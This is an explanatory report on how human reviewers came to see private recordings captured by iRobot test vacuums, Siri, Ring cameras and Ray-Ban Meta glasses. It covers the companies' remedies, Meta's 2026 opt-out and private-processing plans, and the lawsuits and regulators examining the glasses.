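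In autumn 2020, some of the workers in Venezuela who labelled images from robot vacuums posted a few of them in online groups about their work. *MIT Technology Review* obtained 15 of the images and first reported the leak in 2022, in an article listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 521*. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and another showed a boy of about eight or nine. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, said in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that the workers wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela, and weren't trying to violate anyone's privacy. A private channel for such questions might have prevented the leak.

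The testers knew the robot was recording, because they had signed agreements and it had a sticker about the recording, but many did not know who would look at the pictures. The general test agreement let iRobot use images for "machine learning and object detection" but did not mention that people would view them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). An iRobot spokesperson replied that tests involving annotation had specific terms. One tester, Greg, had expected software to do about 80% of the work and people to look only at the exceptions.

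iRobot left the filtering to the testers. Its agreement encouraged them to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot was working. This is a lot to ask of one person in a shared home, and nobody else in the household had signed the agreement. iRobot did not hide faces in these images from the annotators. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, wrote that making such images available was necessary to train the robots.

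That defence is weak for the picture of the woman on the toilet. Guo told Marketplace that the screenshot included an instruction to annotators not to tag the image because it was there only for context. Since iRobot did not need a label for it, withholding it would probably have done the company little harm.

iRobot had a much stricter rule for the vacuums it sold. It told Marketplace that its retail J series robots immediately delete any image in which they detect a person. This protects more than blurring does, but it still depends on a detector, and iRobot gave no miss rate. The rule also suits a vacuum better than a pair of glasses. A vacuum can learn to recognise socks from pictures with nobody in them, but wearers often ask Meta AI about people.

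iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the reporters asked about the images. It said that it had notified the people in the 15 images, but did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would notify other testers. It also promised measures to prevent another leak without saying what they were. Guo's impression was that iRobot objected to the images being online but saw nothing wrong with contractors seeing faces.

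iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, as Fortune reported. Its 2023 statement about deleting images of people is still the latest known account of how it handles customers' pictures, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

### Accidental Siri recordings

Apple introduced "Hey Siri" in 2014 so that people could start its voice assistant without pressing a button. Siri sometimes mistook other sounds for the phrase and accidentally recorded conversations, and contractors received some of the recordings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ray-Ban Meta glasses can also mistake other sounds for "Hey Meta".

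The public learned that contractors were listening to Siri recordings in July 2019, when the *Guardian* published the account of an anonymous contractor who checked whether Siri was responding to real requests. The contractor described hearing medical information, drug deals and couples having sex, according to MacRumors' *Contractors Working on Siri 'Regularly' Hear Recordings of Drug Deals* (2019). Apple replied that reviewers worked in secure facilities and had to keep what they heard confidential.

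A month later, Apple said in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that reviewers had listened to less than 0.2% of requests. Someone who used Siri ten times a day would make about 3,650 requests a year. If Apple chose recordings at random, reviewers could have heard up to seven of them on average.

Reviewers' tasks included checking whether the user had meant to wake Siri, so hearing accidental recordings was part of the job. Filtering these out beforehand is difficult, because software that could always recognise an accidental activation would not have started recording. A larger model on a server can catch some of the mistakes afterwards, but reviewers will still hear the ones it misses.

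Apple did not describe any step that removed private conversations before review. It labelled each recording with a random code for the device, not the user's name or Apple ID, and broke the link to that code after six months. Because the code stayed the same for months, a reviewer could in principle have connected several recordings from one device.

Apple suspended the reviews and apologised. It said they would resume that autumn under new rules:

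- Apple would no longer keep audio recordings by default.
- Reviewers would hear audio only from users who had opted in.
- Only Apple employees, not contractors, would listen.
- Apple would work to delete any recording that turned out to be accidental.

These rules largely remain in place. Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 2026, still limits audio review to Apple employees and to recordings from users who opt in. The random code now changes several times an hour, which makes it much harder to link one person's recordings to each other. Apple may keep the data for up to two years, or longer for the small share that people have reviewed.

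Apple requires users to opt in before people can review their Siri audio, but not their transcripts, although UploadVR describes the opt-in as covering Siri conversations in general. By default, Apple still stores transcripts of what people say to Siri and may review some of them, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated February 2026. A person can therefore read part of a conversation that Siri recorded by accident, even if the user never opted in. Reading a transcript is less intrusive than listening to a couple in bed, but it can reveal private information such as a medical diagnosis just as fully.

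On 22 September 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $95 million settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025), a class action that also concerned accidental recordings. The settlement covers US owners of Siri devices whose private conversations reached Apple or third parties through an unintended activation between September 2014 and the end of 2024. Payments were about $8.02 per device, for up to five devices, according to iDrop News' *Apple’s $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving*.

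Apple also agreed to permanently delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019 and publish a page explaining the opt-in, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. When the judge approved the settlement, the newest of those recordings were almost six years old. The reported terms include nothing about any speech models Apple had trained on the recordings.

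### Customers' videos at Ring

Ring's customers deliberately recorded with its indoor cameras, using them as baby monitors and to watch over private rooms, including bedrooms and bathrooms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in May 2023 over who else could see the footage. Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The details below come from the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023).

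Until September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos. Until July of that year, they could also download and share the videos without technical restrictions. Some had a business reason to watch, such as helping a customer or labelling people and objects to train algorithms. But access was not limited to people doing this work, so an engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could open footage of customers' bedrooms.

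Between June and August 2017, one Ring employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom" and "Spy Cam", often for an hour or more a day. Ring found out only because a colleague reported him, and her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The FTC alleges that Ring cannot know how often such viewing happened, because it lacked basic monitoring before February 2019.

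The complaint does not mention a filter. Blurring faces in the annotators' copies would not have stopped this man, because he could open the stored originals. Meta's filter has the same limit, since a usable copy stays on the server. Only access controls would protect wearers from Meta staff browsing those copies, though the Swedish investigation was not about such browsing.

Ring tightened access in stages:

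- From September 2017, customer service agents needed a customer's consent to view videos.
- In early 2018, Ring limited research and development to videos that customers had posted publicly and those from employees, contractors, friends and family who had agreed in writing. It also began to require engineers to have a business need before opening customers' videos.
- From February 2019, most employees and contractors needed the customer's consent to view a private video.

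Most of these changes came years before the FTC sued. On 16 June 2023, a federal court imposed legal obligations on Ring in the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) and required it to pay $5.8 million. The FTC later sent customers refunds totalling more than $5.6 million, according to Security Magazine.

### What the Ring order required the company to delete

The order did not require Ring to delete all of its old videos. It covered three kinds of material:

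- **Annotated recordings.** Ring had 30 days to delete recordings from before 1 March 2018 that employees or contractors had reviewed and annotated for research and development.
- **Face embeddings.** These are sets of numbers that software computes from a picture of a face, for example to compare it with other faces. Ring had 90 days to delete any that it had collected before the same date.
- **Models and algorithms.** Ring also had 90 days to delete any that it could reasonably identify as having come, even in part, from reviewing and annotating those recordings.

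The last requirement is the most unusual of the three. If Ring had deleted only the recordings, it could have kept the benefit of having used them without proper consent. But the order allowed Ring to keep a model if deleting it was "technically infeasible" and its chief executive explained why in a sworn statement to the FTC. That exception could matter a lot if Ring had built later products on the early models.

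For 20 years, until June 2043, the order also bars Ring's staff and contractors from reviewing customers' recordings unless someone authorised to use the account gives express consent. It makes exceptions for purposes such as answering legal demands, investigating suspected crime and preventing harm. Ring must record each time an employee or contractor opens a recording, check every year that the restrictions are working, and have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. These obligations are the best available guide to Ring's practice today, though they do not show how well the company complies.

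To get consent under the order, Ring has to explain the review separately from its privacy policy and terms of service. Accepting general terms does not count. Before 2018, Ring relied on lengthy terms and, briefly, a checkbox for accepting them. The "clear user consent" that Meta claimed for the glasses would not meet this standard either, although the order does not bind Meta.

Even this definition leaves out most of the people on camera. A parent can consent for the account, but a babysitter or visiting child has no say. If an account user posts a video publicly, the restrictions on human review no longer cover it, regardless of what the other people in it want.

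### How these remedies compare with Meta's filter

The table compares the three cases with the glasses as they were when the Swedish investigation came out.

| Product | Did someone mean to record? | Known filtering before review | Who could see or hear it | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iRobot test vacuums, 2020 | Yes, though not every scene | Testers had to clear away sensitive things | Scale AI's workers | iRobot ended the contract |
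| Siri, until 2019 | Often not | None, but a code replaced the user's name | Reviewers, including contractors | Opt-in for audio, heard only by employees |
| Ring cameras, until 2017 | Yes | None | All employees and hundreds of contractors | Access limits and consent, then a deletion order |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, early 2026 | Sometimes not | Software blurred faces | Sama's annotators | Meta ended the contract |

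Among Apple, Ring, iRobot and Meta, only Meta is known to have run software over the material to hide people's identities before reviewers saw it. Yet Meta launched camera glasses after Apple had apologised and changed its rules in 2019, and still did not ask wearers separately whether strangers could look at their pictures.

Ending a contract is the weakest of these responses, although it made more sense for iRobot than for Meta. Scale AI's workers had leaked the images, so iRobot had reason to doubt that Scale AI could keep its data safe. Sama's annotators are not known to have leaked any footage, and a new contractor would see the same uncovered faces.

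A big advantage of an opt-in like Apple's over a filter is that it does not depend on a detector. If a wearer has not agreed to review and Meta respects that choice, annotators will not see the wearer's footage, however dark the room is. Suppose that a filter misses 10% of faces and that one wearer in ten opts in. If Meta then reviews a tenth as many clips, annotators see about a tenth as many uncovered faces, the same improvement as raising the filter's recall from 90% to 99%. But if Meta takes ten times as many clips from each willing wearer, annotators see just as many uncovered faces as before.

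Consent also works better for Siri than for a camera worn on the face. For the bedroom clip, Meta would have asked only the husband to opt in. If he had agreed months earlier, perhaps thinking he would ask the glasses about plants, his wife would still have needed a filter to protect her.

Apple's rule that only employees may listen is harder to judge. A company can train and supervise its own staff more closely than a contractor's, and fewer people may hear each recording. But the man who watched 81 women was a Ring employee. Limiting which files he could open and logging who opened each one would probably have done more to stop him than any rule about who employed him. Those controls would not protect people from an annotator whose job is to look at the clip.

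Deleting a recording can't prevent that first viewing, though it can stop more people from seeing the footage. Apple's promise to delete accidental recordings applies only after a person or software has recognised that a recording was accidental. The Ring order went further by requiring the deletion of models as well as footage. A similar rule for the glasses would give Meta a stronger reason to obtain consent before training on wearers' footage, because it could later have to delete the model too.

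## Meta's September 2026 opt-out and private processing plan

Until September 2026, the only known way to keep new pictures away from Meta's annotators was to turn the assistant off. Meta then announced two measures for people who want to keep using it. They are a setting that stops Meta storing the pictures Meta AI receives, and a plan to process requests on servers where Meta's staff cannot see them. Neither makes the filter better at finding faces, but a missed face matters much less if the picture never reaches an annotator.

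### What the new setting covers

*Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'* (Bell, 2026) reported the change on 24 September. Wearers can find the setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", in the glasses settings of the Meta AI app. Meta explains it on a help page, which *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026) summarises.

| Material | What happens when the wearer turns the setting off |
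|---|---|
| Pictures and video that the glasses capture for Meta AI | Meta does not store them, show them to people or train on them |
| Photos and videos taken for the wearer's gallery | No change; they stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them |
| Voice interactions with Meta AI | No change |
| AI-written descriptions of pictures, and camera exposure settings | No change |
| Material shared with Meta AI through Messenger or Instagram | No change |
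| Pictures that Meta processed earlier | No change |

This is a big improvement for anyone who relies on the assistant. A blind wearer can turn the setting off and still ask what a letter says. The only loss Meta mentions is that visual reminders may be less available. The setting should also cover pictures the glasses take by accident, since Meta's systems treat those as ordinary questions.

The exception for AI-written descriptions is worrying because they can reveal much of what the picture showed. A description of the bedroom clip might read "a woman changing her clothes beside a bed", and a description of a hospital letter could include the diagnosis. Meta apparently classes this text as metadata, along with the exposure settings. It is unclear how long Meta keeps the descriptions or whether people read them. Apple's opt-in has a similar gap, since it covers Siri recordings but not transcripts.

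Meta's *Manage your voice activity log for AI glasses* describes reviewers checking responses to voice commands, so they may also still hear the question. A question such as "has this rash spread?" would reveal something private even if the reviewer couldn't see the rash.

### Who will turn it off

Bell's headline says that Meta will stop the training "if you opt out", which suggests that the setting is on by default. However, wearers can also make the choice when they first set up the glasses or when the app notifies them. Some owners may therefore have to answer a question, and their answers will depend heavily on how Meta words it and which option is already selected.

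At least some owners seem to have had the setting by 25 September, when Bell published instructions for using it. It is unclear which countries have it. In November, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) still urged every owner to change one setting, probably this one.

The default setting greatly affects how many uncovered faces annotators see. If review were opt-in, like Apple's, and only one wearer in ten agreed, annotators might see 90% fewer. If one in ten turns storage off under an opt-out, they would see only 10% fewer, or no fewer if Meta replaces the missing clips with clips from other wearers.

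The people who leave storage on may also be the ones who most need protection. Unlike people who have read about the Nairobi annotators, those who don't realise that the glasses send pictures to Meta have no reason to look for the setting.

For these wearers, Meta still relies on filtering, and it has not said whether it has improved the filter since the spring.

### How private processing would work

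With the setting off, a picture still reaches Meta's servers in readable form because the assistant has to process it. The wearer must trust Meta to discard it afterwards, and private processing is meant to reduce the need for that trust.

Meta built Private Processing for WhatsApp, where its servers normally cannot read people's messages but an AI model has to read them to summarise them. The company first described the system in April 2025, in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). It set out a version for the glasses on 23 September 2026, which Pogorelec explains in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026). Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, gives more detail about the original system.

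If a wearer asked about a plant, the request would go through roughly these steps:

1. The glasses collect digital tokens in advance, at random times. A token proves that a request comes from an authorised user without showing which one. A relay run by another company forwards the request, so that Meta does not see the wearer's internet address.
2. Meta's gateway chooses a server with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area where the AI model runs. The processor encrypts the memory in this area and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and administrators.
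3. The glasses check the software before they send the picture. The server's processor has computed a short fingerprint of the software in the sealed area and signed it with a key unique to the chip. Any change to the software would change the fingerprint. The glasses look for a match in a public ledger, where Meta can add entries but cannot alter old ones. If they find none, they do not connect.
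4. The glasses send the picture in encrypted form, and only the sealed area can decrypt it. The model works out that the plant is mint and sends back an encrypted answer.
5. In the WhatsApp system, the sealed area keeps nothing once the session ends. The glasses would work differently for features that recall earlier moments. The software would encrypt the information with a key from the user before it left the sealed area, and Meta would store the encrypted copy. To use it again, the wearer's device would have to supply the key.

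The third step is the main difference from an ordinary promise. To copy pictures to annotators secretly, Meta would have to change the software, and the new version would need its own entry in the ledger. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the server is running software Meta has logged, so someone still has to examine that software. For WhatsApp, Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but keeps the AI models and their standing instructions private.

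Private processing could protect the wearer even if the filter missed every face, because annotators would have no footage to view. A company can still use both methods. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction and encrypted data among the protections for Google's glasses.

Pero (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing* on 28 September that Meta had neither launched private processing on the glasses nor decided which features would use it. No known report since then describes a launch. Pogorelec's headline, however, gives the impression that Meta has already locked itself out. The choice of features could matter more than the details of the encryption. If Meta used the system only for remembering past conversations, pictures of plants and letters could still go to annotators unless the wearer had turned storage off.

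### What Meta could still see

According to the white paper on WhatsApp, Meta's engineers cannot log in to the sealed area, so they rely on the error messages and performance figures it sends out. The software releases only the types of message that Meta has approved as free of private data. Some features connect directly to the chosen server, which can reveal the user's IP address to Meta, but not the content of the request.

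Web searches are a larger gap. When a request requires current information, the model sends a search query in plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries per request and does not attach the user's identity to them. It limits each query to 100 characters, but that is enough for a person's name and address. Users can also turn searching off. If the glasses worked the same way, a question about a pill bottle could send the name of the medicine outside the sealed area.

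Meta also acknowledges some weaknesses in the hardware. The chipmaker AMD does not promise protection against certain attacks that infer secrets from a processor's behaviour, and data moves unencrypted between some linked Nvidia chips. Exploiting these weaknesses would take considerable skill or access to a data centre, so they seem a much smaller risk to an ordinary wearer than annotators viewing the pictures.

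Mistakes in the software may be more likely. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security company Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the WhatsApp system before its launch, eight of them high-severity. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run code that copied every message, and the fingerprint check would still have passed. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into the sealed area once reuse its credentials to impersonate it indefinitely.

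Meta fixed both of these flaws. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems, partly resolved four, and chose to leave eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that such systems can protect privacy if engineers get many small details right.

The audit is good evidence that Meta took the WhatsApp system seriously, and it gives outsiders far more information than Meta has published about its Ray-Ban filter. But it does not cover the glasses. Meta plans to add storage and search functions there that the WhatsApp system did not have, and those functions would need a separate audit.

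### Bystanders and the need for training pictures

Bystanders have no setting to change. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026), NOYB lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli says they first need to know they are being recorded, and then have to approach the wearer and ask for the footage to be deleted. Many would not know they were being recorded. In a study by the German organisation HateAid, cited by Soares, 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on the glasses as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

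Asking the wearer may not work. A picture taken for Meta AI does not appear in the wearer's camera roll, so the wearer could search the phone, find nothing and honestly tell the bystander that there is no picture. The bystander also can't tell whether the wearer has turned storage off.

Bystanders benefit when a wearer opts out, but the choice is the wearer's, as it would be under an opt-in. In *Meta's new motto* (Fried, 2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, argued that confidential processing does not solve the problem of putting surveillance devices out into the world. He is right about the recording itself, but private processing could prevent the further harm of being watched by a stranger at a contractor's office.

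Meta also has a reason to limit its use of private processing, because each feature it moves there leaves its annotators with fewer answers to check. Its handling of Muse, its new personal assistant, suggests how it may balance privacy with its use of people's data. Fried reports that Meta has made privacy a centrepiece of Muse and will soon offer an option that prevents the company from accessing users' data. Yet by default, Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models.

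Volunteers could supply some of the training pictures instead, but their pictures would cost more than customers' pictures, and they may not hold the camera as awkwardly as someone asking a real question in a hurry. That is a fair reason to want some pictures from customers, but it does not justify taking them from people who have not expressly agreed.

### The super-sensing prototype

The glasses may soon take many more pictures. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Meta was testing a prototype with a feature called "super sensing", which would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Software would extract and store information from the sound and photos so that an AI model could later answer questions, such as where the wearer had left their keys. Meta would not keep the original recordings or photos.

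At one photo every five seconds, the glasses would take 5,760 photos in an eight-hour day. EgoBlur found 93.8% of faces in colour footage from Meta's research glasses. At that rate, if a quarter of the photos showed one face each, it would leave about 90 faces a day unblurred for each wearer. Discarding the photos is therefore far safer than blurring them and sending them to annotators.

The extracted information could still be sensitive. SiliconANGLE warns that it can include exact locations and device serial numbers. Even without a photo, a note that a particular visitor arrived at nine in the evening and left at seven the next morning is private. The new storage setting does not cover this kind of information. If Meta applied the same rule to super sensing, turning off "visual data" would not stop the company from keeping written descriptions of what the camera captured.

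UploadVR's *Meta still internally debating privacy of always on AI glasses* reports that Meta currently plans to leave the recording light off during super sensing, though people at the company disagree about this. The argument for leaving it off is that the wearer could not view the images and Meta would not store them after processing. This argument is weak because a bystander may object to the camera even if nobody keeps the images. In a July list of answers about the glasses, Meta (2026) wrote that the light blinks whenever the glasses capture something "for your gallery". Photos from super sensing would never reach the gallery, so Meta could leave the light off without contradicting that statement.

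Meta says it does not comment on internal prototypes, but its plan for private processing looks well suited to this one. Pogorelec lists continuous transcription, long-term recall and searches that draw on context among the tasks the system should handle. A wearer who asks about a plant needs none of these. Meta may be building the sealed servers partly so that it can sell glasses that record all day.

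People inside Meta also disagree about whether to train AI on what super sensing collects, according to SiliconANGLE. If they decide to, discarding the photos will keep annotators from checking the descriptions made from them. For example, an annotator cannot tell whether "a woman changing her clothes" is accurate without seeing the photo.

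## Lawsuits and regulators examining the glasses

Meta has not published a miss rate for its filter. A court or regulator could force the company to disclose one, but none was known to have done so as of early December 2026. Wearers and bystanders are suing Meta in the United States, a court in Amsterdam is due to rule by 24 December, and several regulators have asked questions or given advice.

### The class action in California

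On 4 March 2026, five days after the Swedish investigation came out, Gina Bartone of New Jersey and Mateo Canu of California sued Meta and Luxottica of America, which sell the glasses together, in a federal court in San Francisco. They wanted to represent everyone in the US who had bought the glasses. Truth in Advertising's *Meta AI “Smart” Glasses* lists seven similar suits that other plaintiffs filed in the same district that month.

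MediaLaws' *Designed for Privacy?* points out that the first complaint was mainly about consumer protection. Bartone and Canu said that false promises had persuaded them to buy the glasses. They asked for damages and an order requiring Meta to correct its advertising. The harm in these claims is the money they spent, whether or not anyone saw their footage.

Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) broadened the case on 26 March. It has 19 plaintiffs and adds a class of users, who allege that Meta recorded their private moments and passed the recordings to contractors without consent. These claims depend much more than the original ones on what annotators saw.

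Two of the parallel suits could produce useful evidence about the filter. Canady's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the glasses make and keep recordings that wearers never intended. Meta's records of false wakes, if his lawyers obtain them, could show how often this happens. Stearns's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names Sama as a co-defendant. Sama would have to answer requests for documents such as the annotators' instructions and any reports of uncovered faces, if these survive its liquidation.

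Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders* describes a consolidated case, so the court has since combined at least some of the suits.

### What the lawyers allege about the blurring

Clarkson Law Firm mainly challenges a slogan from Meta's website, "designed for privacy, controlled by you". On the same page, Meta told buyers that the glasses were "Built for your privacy and others' too". It also described the filter there, promising "steps to protect people's privacy" when an AI feature uses the camera, such as taking out important details that could identify someone.

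The lawyers contrast this sentence with the annotators' accounts. In one paragraph of the complaint, they allege that anonymisation "did not reliably work" and that some faces were still visible, which is a fair summary of the testimony. Elsewhere they write that annotators say it "does not work". They repeated this stronger claim in August, according to MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026). It would be much harder to prove than the claim that the filter sometimes fails, because Meta could rebut it by showing the court a batch of properly blurred faces.

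The lawyers also overstate how much footage leaves the glasses. They allege the glasses send images to Meta whenever a wearer takes a photo or starts a recording, but photos taken with the button normally go only to the wearer's phone.

The complaint's claims about blurring come from the Swedish investigation, so it contains no new evidence about the filter. The lawyers also allege that Meta sent each plaintiff's own footage to Sama, but only "on information and belief", which means the plaintiffs believe this but don't know it first-hand.

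Wearers can't tell whether annotators have viewed their pictures, because annotators see only some of the pictures that Meta receives. In a hypothetical case where Meta picks one picture in 1,000 at random for review, a wearer who sent 500 pictures would have about a 39% chance of having at least one viewed. Only records from Meta or its contractors could show whose pictures were reviewed.

The filter's failure rate matters most for Meta's sentence about removing identifiable information. Meta can reply that it promised only to take steps, and that blurring faces was one, but the test under California's advertising law is roughly whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Meta's description seems fair if the filter missed one face in 1,000, but many buyers would rightly feel misled if it missed one in five.

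The slogan could be misleading even if the filter never missed a face, because a stranger could still have watched a wearer undress. A jury could therefore find against Meta without deciding how well the filter worked.

### Meta's defence and Sama's statement

A Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them," according to Hong's *‘Feeding the beast’* (2026). MediaLaws reports that Meta had filed no formal defence by May. In *Smart Glasses and Privacy* (2026), the law firm Barnes & Thornburg expects the company to argue that its terms and privacy policies disclosed human review.

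This argument is weaker for pictures than for voice recordings, because Meta would have to rely on its separate AI terms. If a judge finds those terms clear enough, the buyers' case could largely end before anyone examines the filter.

According to Barnes & Thornburg, Meta said it had been in contact with Sama, which said it was not aware of any workflow in which annotators reviewed sexual or objectionable content or faces remained "consistently unblurred".

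Sama's narrowly worded statement could be true even if the annotators are right, though it seems to contradict them. If a filter left one face in ten uncovered, the faces would not be consistently unblurred. Annotators could have come across sexual clips in projects about furniture even if Sama had no project for reviewing such content. Sama also had a strong reason not to embarrass a client whose contract it wanted to keep. The statement is some evidence that the filter was not completely broken, but the annotators never claimed it was, so the statement does little to weaken their accounts.

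### Bystanders and the September suits

On 31 August, the plaintiffs amended their complaint again to include people who had never bought or worn the glasses but were recorded by them. Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class* reports that dozens of consumers had joined the case by then.

The lawyers argue, in a passage that Hong quotes, that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded still has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes another passage, about bystanders' "faces, bodies, voices, and personal information", of which even a perfect face filter would hide only the faces.

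Adding bystanders to the case could make the filter much more important. Meta can't argue that bystanders accepted its terms, as it can with buyers, so its most natural defense would be that software hid their faces before anyone looked at the footage. A judge could hardly accept that defense without asking how often the filter worked.

Bystanders will find it harder than wearers to prove that Meta has their picture. They have no account with a list of recordings, and many never knew about the camera. Someone could search Meta's stored footage for their faces, but in the filtered copies the search would find only faces the filter had missed.

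More than 70 people then filed separate suits in September. The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) says that they bought the glasses and were recorded with them, while MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) describes them only as users. They claim that Meta exposed intimate or sensitive images of them to workers. Neither outlet explains how they know this. If one of them could show that an annotator saw a particular clip, the lawyers could check whether the filter had covered the faces in it. An uncovered face would be stronger evidence of a filter failure than anonymous testimony, although a single clip cannot establish a failure rate.

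The plaintiffs' lawyers' best chance of learning how often the filters fail is discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over relevant documents. They could ask for Meta's tests of its face detector, or for a random sample of clips as the annotators received them. The public might still never see the results, because judges can seal confidential documents and many class actions settle without a trial, as the Siri case against Apple did. No known ruling in the Meta cases has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

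### When filtered footage is still personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. If no one could identify the people in the filtered footage, Meta could train AI on it and send it anywhere without the GDPR's restrictions.

Blurred footage almost certainly does not count as anonymous, because bodies, voices, homes or the wearer's account can still identify people even if the filter blurs every face.

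Meta could argue that an annotator in Nairobi, with no phone and no access to the account, cannot identify anyone in a blurred clip. A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice gives this argument some support. In a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, the court held that data stripped of names can be personal data for an organisation that can restore the names, but not necessarily for everyone who receives the data. But the court also said that the duty to tell people who will receive their data must be judged from the position of the organisation that collected it. Meta would therefore still have to tell people about its annotators.

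If the footage is personal data, several duties follow:

- **Legal basis.** Meta needs one of the justifications listed in the GDPR, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's own interests do not override.
- **Minimisation.** Meta may use only the data it needs for its purpose, so it would struggle to justify showing annotators the bedroom clip.
- **Sensitive data.** The law normally forbids using information about someone's health or sex life unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.
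- **Transfers.** Meta needs safeguards before it sends the footage to a country outside the EU whose law the European Commission has not approved.

A better filter would help Meta meet all of these duties, but it wouldn't remove any of them. To rely on legitimate interest, for example, Meta has to weigh its need for training pictures against the harm to the people in them. Its case is much stronger if the filter misses one face in 1,000 than if it misses one in ten. To apply this test properly, a regulator would need to ask for the miss rate.

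According to Stephenson Harwood's *Eyes Wide Open?*, the privacy group NOYB argues that training AI on people's data should require their explicit consent. Meta could ask wearers for this in the app, but it has no practical way of asking each person who walks past them.

### Sending pictures to Nairobi

The European Commission can approve a country's data protection law through an adequacy decision, which lets companies send personal data there without extra safeguards. Kenya did not have one, so Meta would have needed another safeguard for any European footage it sent to Sama, most likely standard contract clauses that bind the recipient to EU rules. Meta would also have had to check that Kenyan law allowed Sama to comply with those clauses.

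A Meta executive has argued that the location of the servers matters less than whether the data has equivalent protection. This is roughly correct as a matter of law, but it does not help Meta much here. Under EU guidance, a picture stored on a server in Europe can still count as transferred when a contract annotator elsewhere views it on a screen. Its protection then depends on what the annotator can see and do.

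Sama's office rules made it hard for annotators to copy pictures, but the annotators could still see faces when the blurring failed.

It is unclear how much of the footage reviewed by Sama's annotators came from Europe. The couple in the bedroom clip may well have been in North America, where the GDPR would normally not protect them. An EU regulator would have to establish where the footage came from before it could rule on the transfers. Meta should be able to find this out from its records much more easily than an annotator could from the footage.

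### Questions and advice from regulators

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quickly called the Swedish report's claims "concerning" and said it was writing to Meta to ask how the company met its obligations under UK law, according to Stephenson Harwood. MediaLaws calls this a formal inquiry, which may overstate it, because the ICO had announced only a request for information.

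Meta's answers to a letter from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could settle several open questions about the filter, such as how engineers tested it. If the answers are vague, the ICO can formally demand the information. No known report describes Meta's reply or any decision by the ICO.

Kenyan authorities also have an inquiry with no known result. They are in some ways better placed than the ICO because the annotators and their former offices are in Nairobi. Investigators could ask people who had seen hundreds of filtered clips how often a face was visible, though this will become harder as time passes. The answers would be rough estimates from memory, but more informative than the word "sometimes".

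Italy's data protection authority had sent Meta formal questions about the glasses before the Swedish report, as Stephenson Harwood notes. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for most of Meta's EU business, because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. It is the regulator most likely to be able to order Meta to produce test results and to fine it if the filter was inadequate.

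The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued a statement on smart glasses on 13 October. Soares reports that, under the statement, manufacturers and service providers cannot shift their legal duties onto wearers. Meta's policy makes users responsible for not capturing sensitive content, but by this standard Meta could not simply blame a wearer who left the glasses running on a bedside table for what reaches an annotator. The statement is not binding, but national regulators wrote it together, so it is a good indication of how they would approach a case.

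On 19 November, after examining six models of AI camera glasses, the Dutch Data Protection Authority recommended that consumers hold off on buying any for everyday use, and urged venue owners to ban them. The advice is useful to buyers but does not oblige Meta to change or disclose anything. Soares does not mention any test of the filter, and the regulator could not have measured its performance just by trying on the glasses, because the filter runs on Meta's servers.

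### The Dutch case

The legal action closest to a decision is in Amsterdam. Around the end of September, lawyers for the Dutch foundations Offlimits and The Firewall sent Meta a letter demanding that it stop selling the glasses in the Netherlands (Darroch, 2026, *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*). They argued that the glasses breach criminal laws against filming people without their consent. The consumers' association Consumentenbond later joined them, and the three groups put their case to the court on 26 November (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*).

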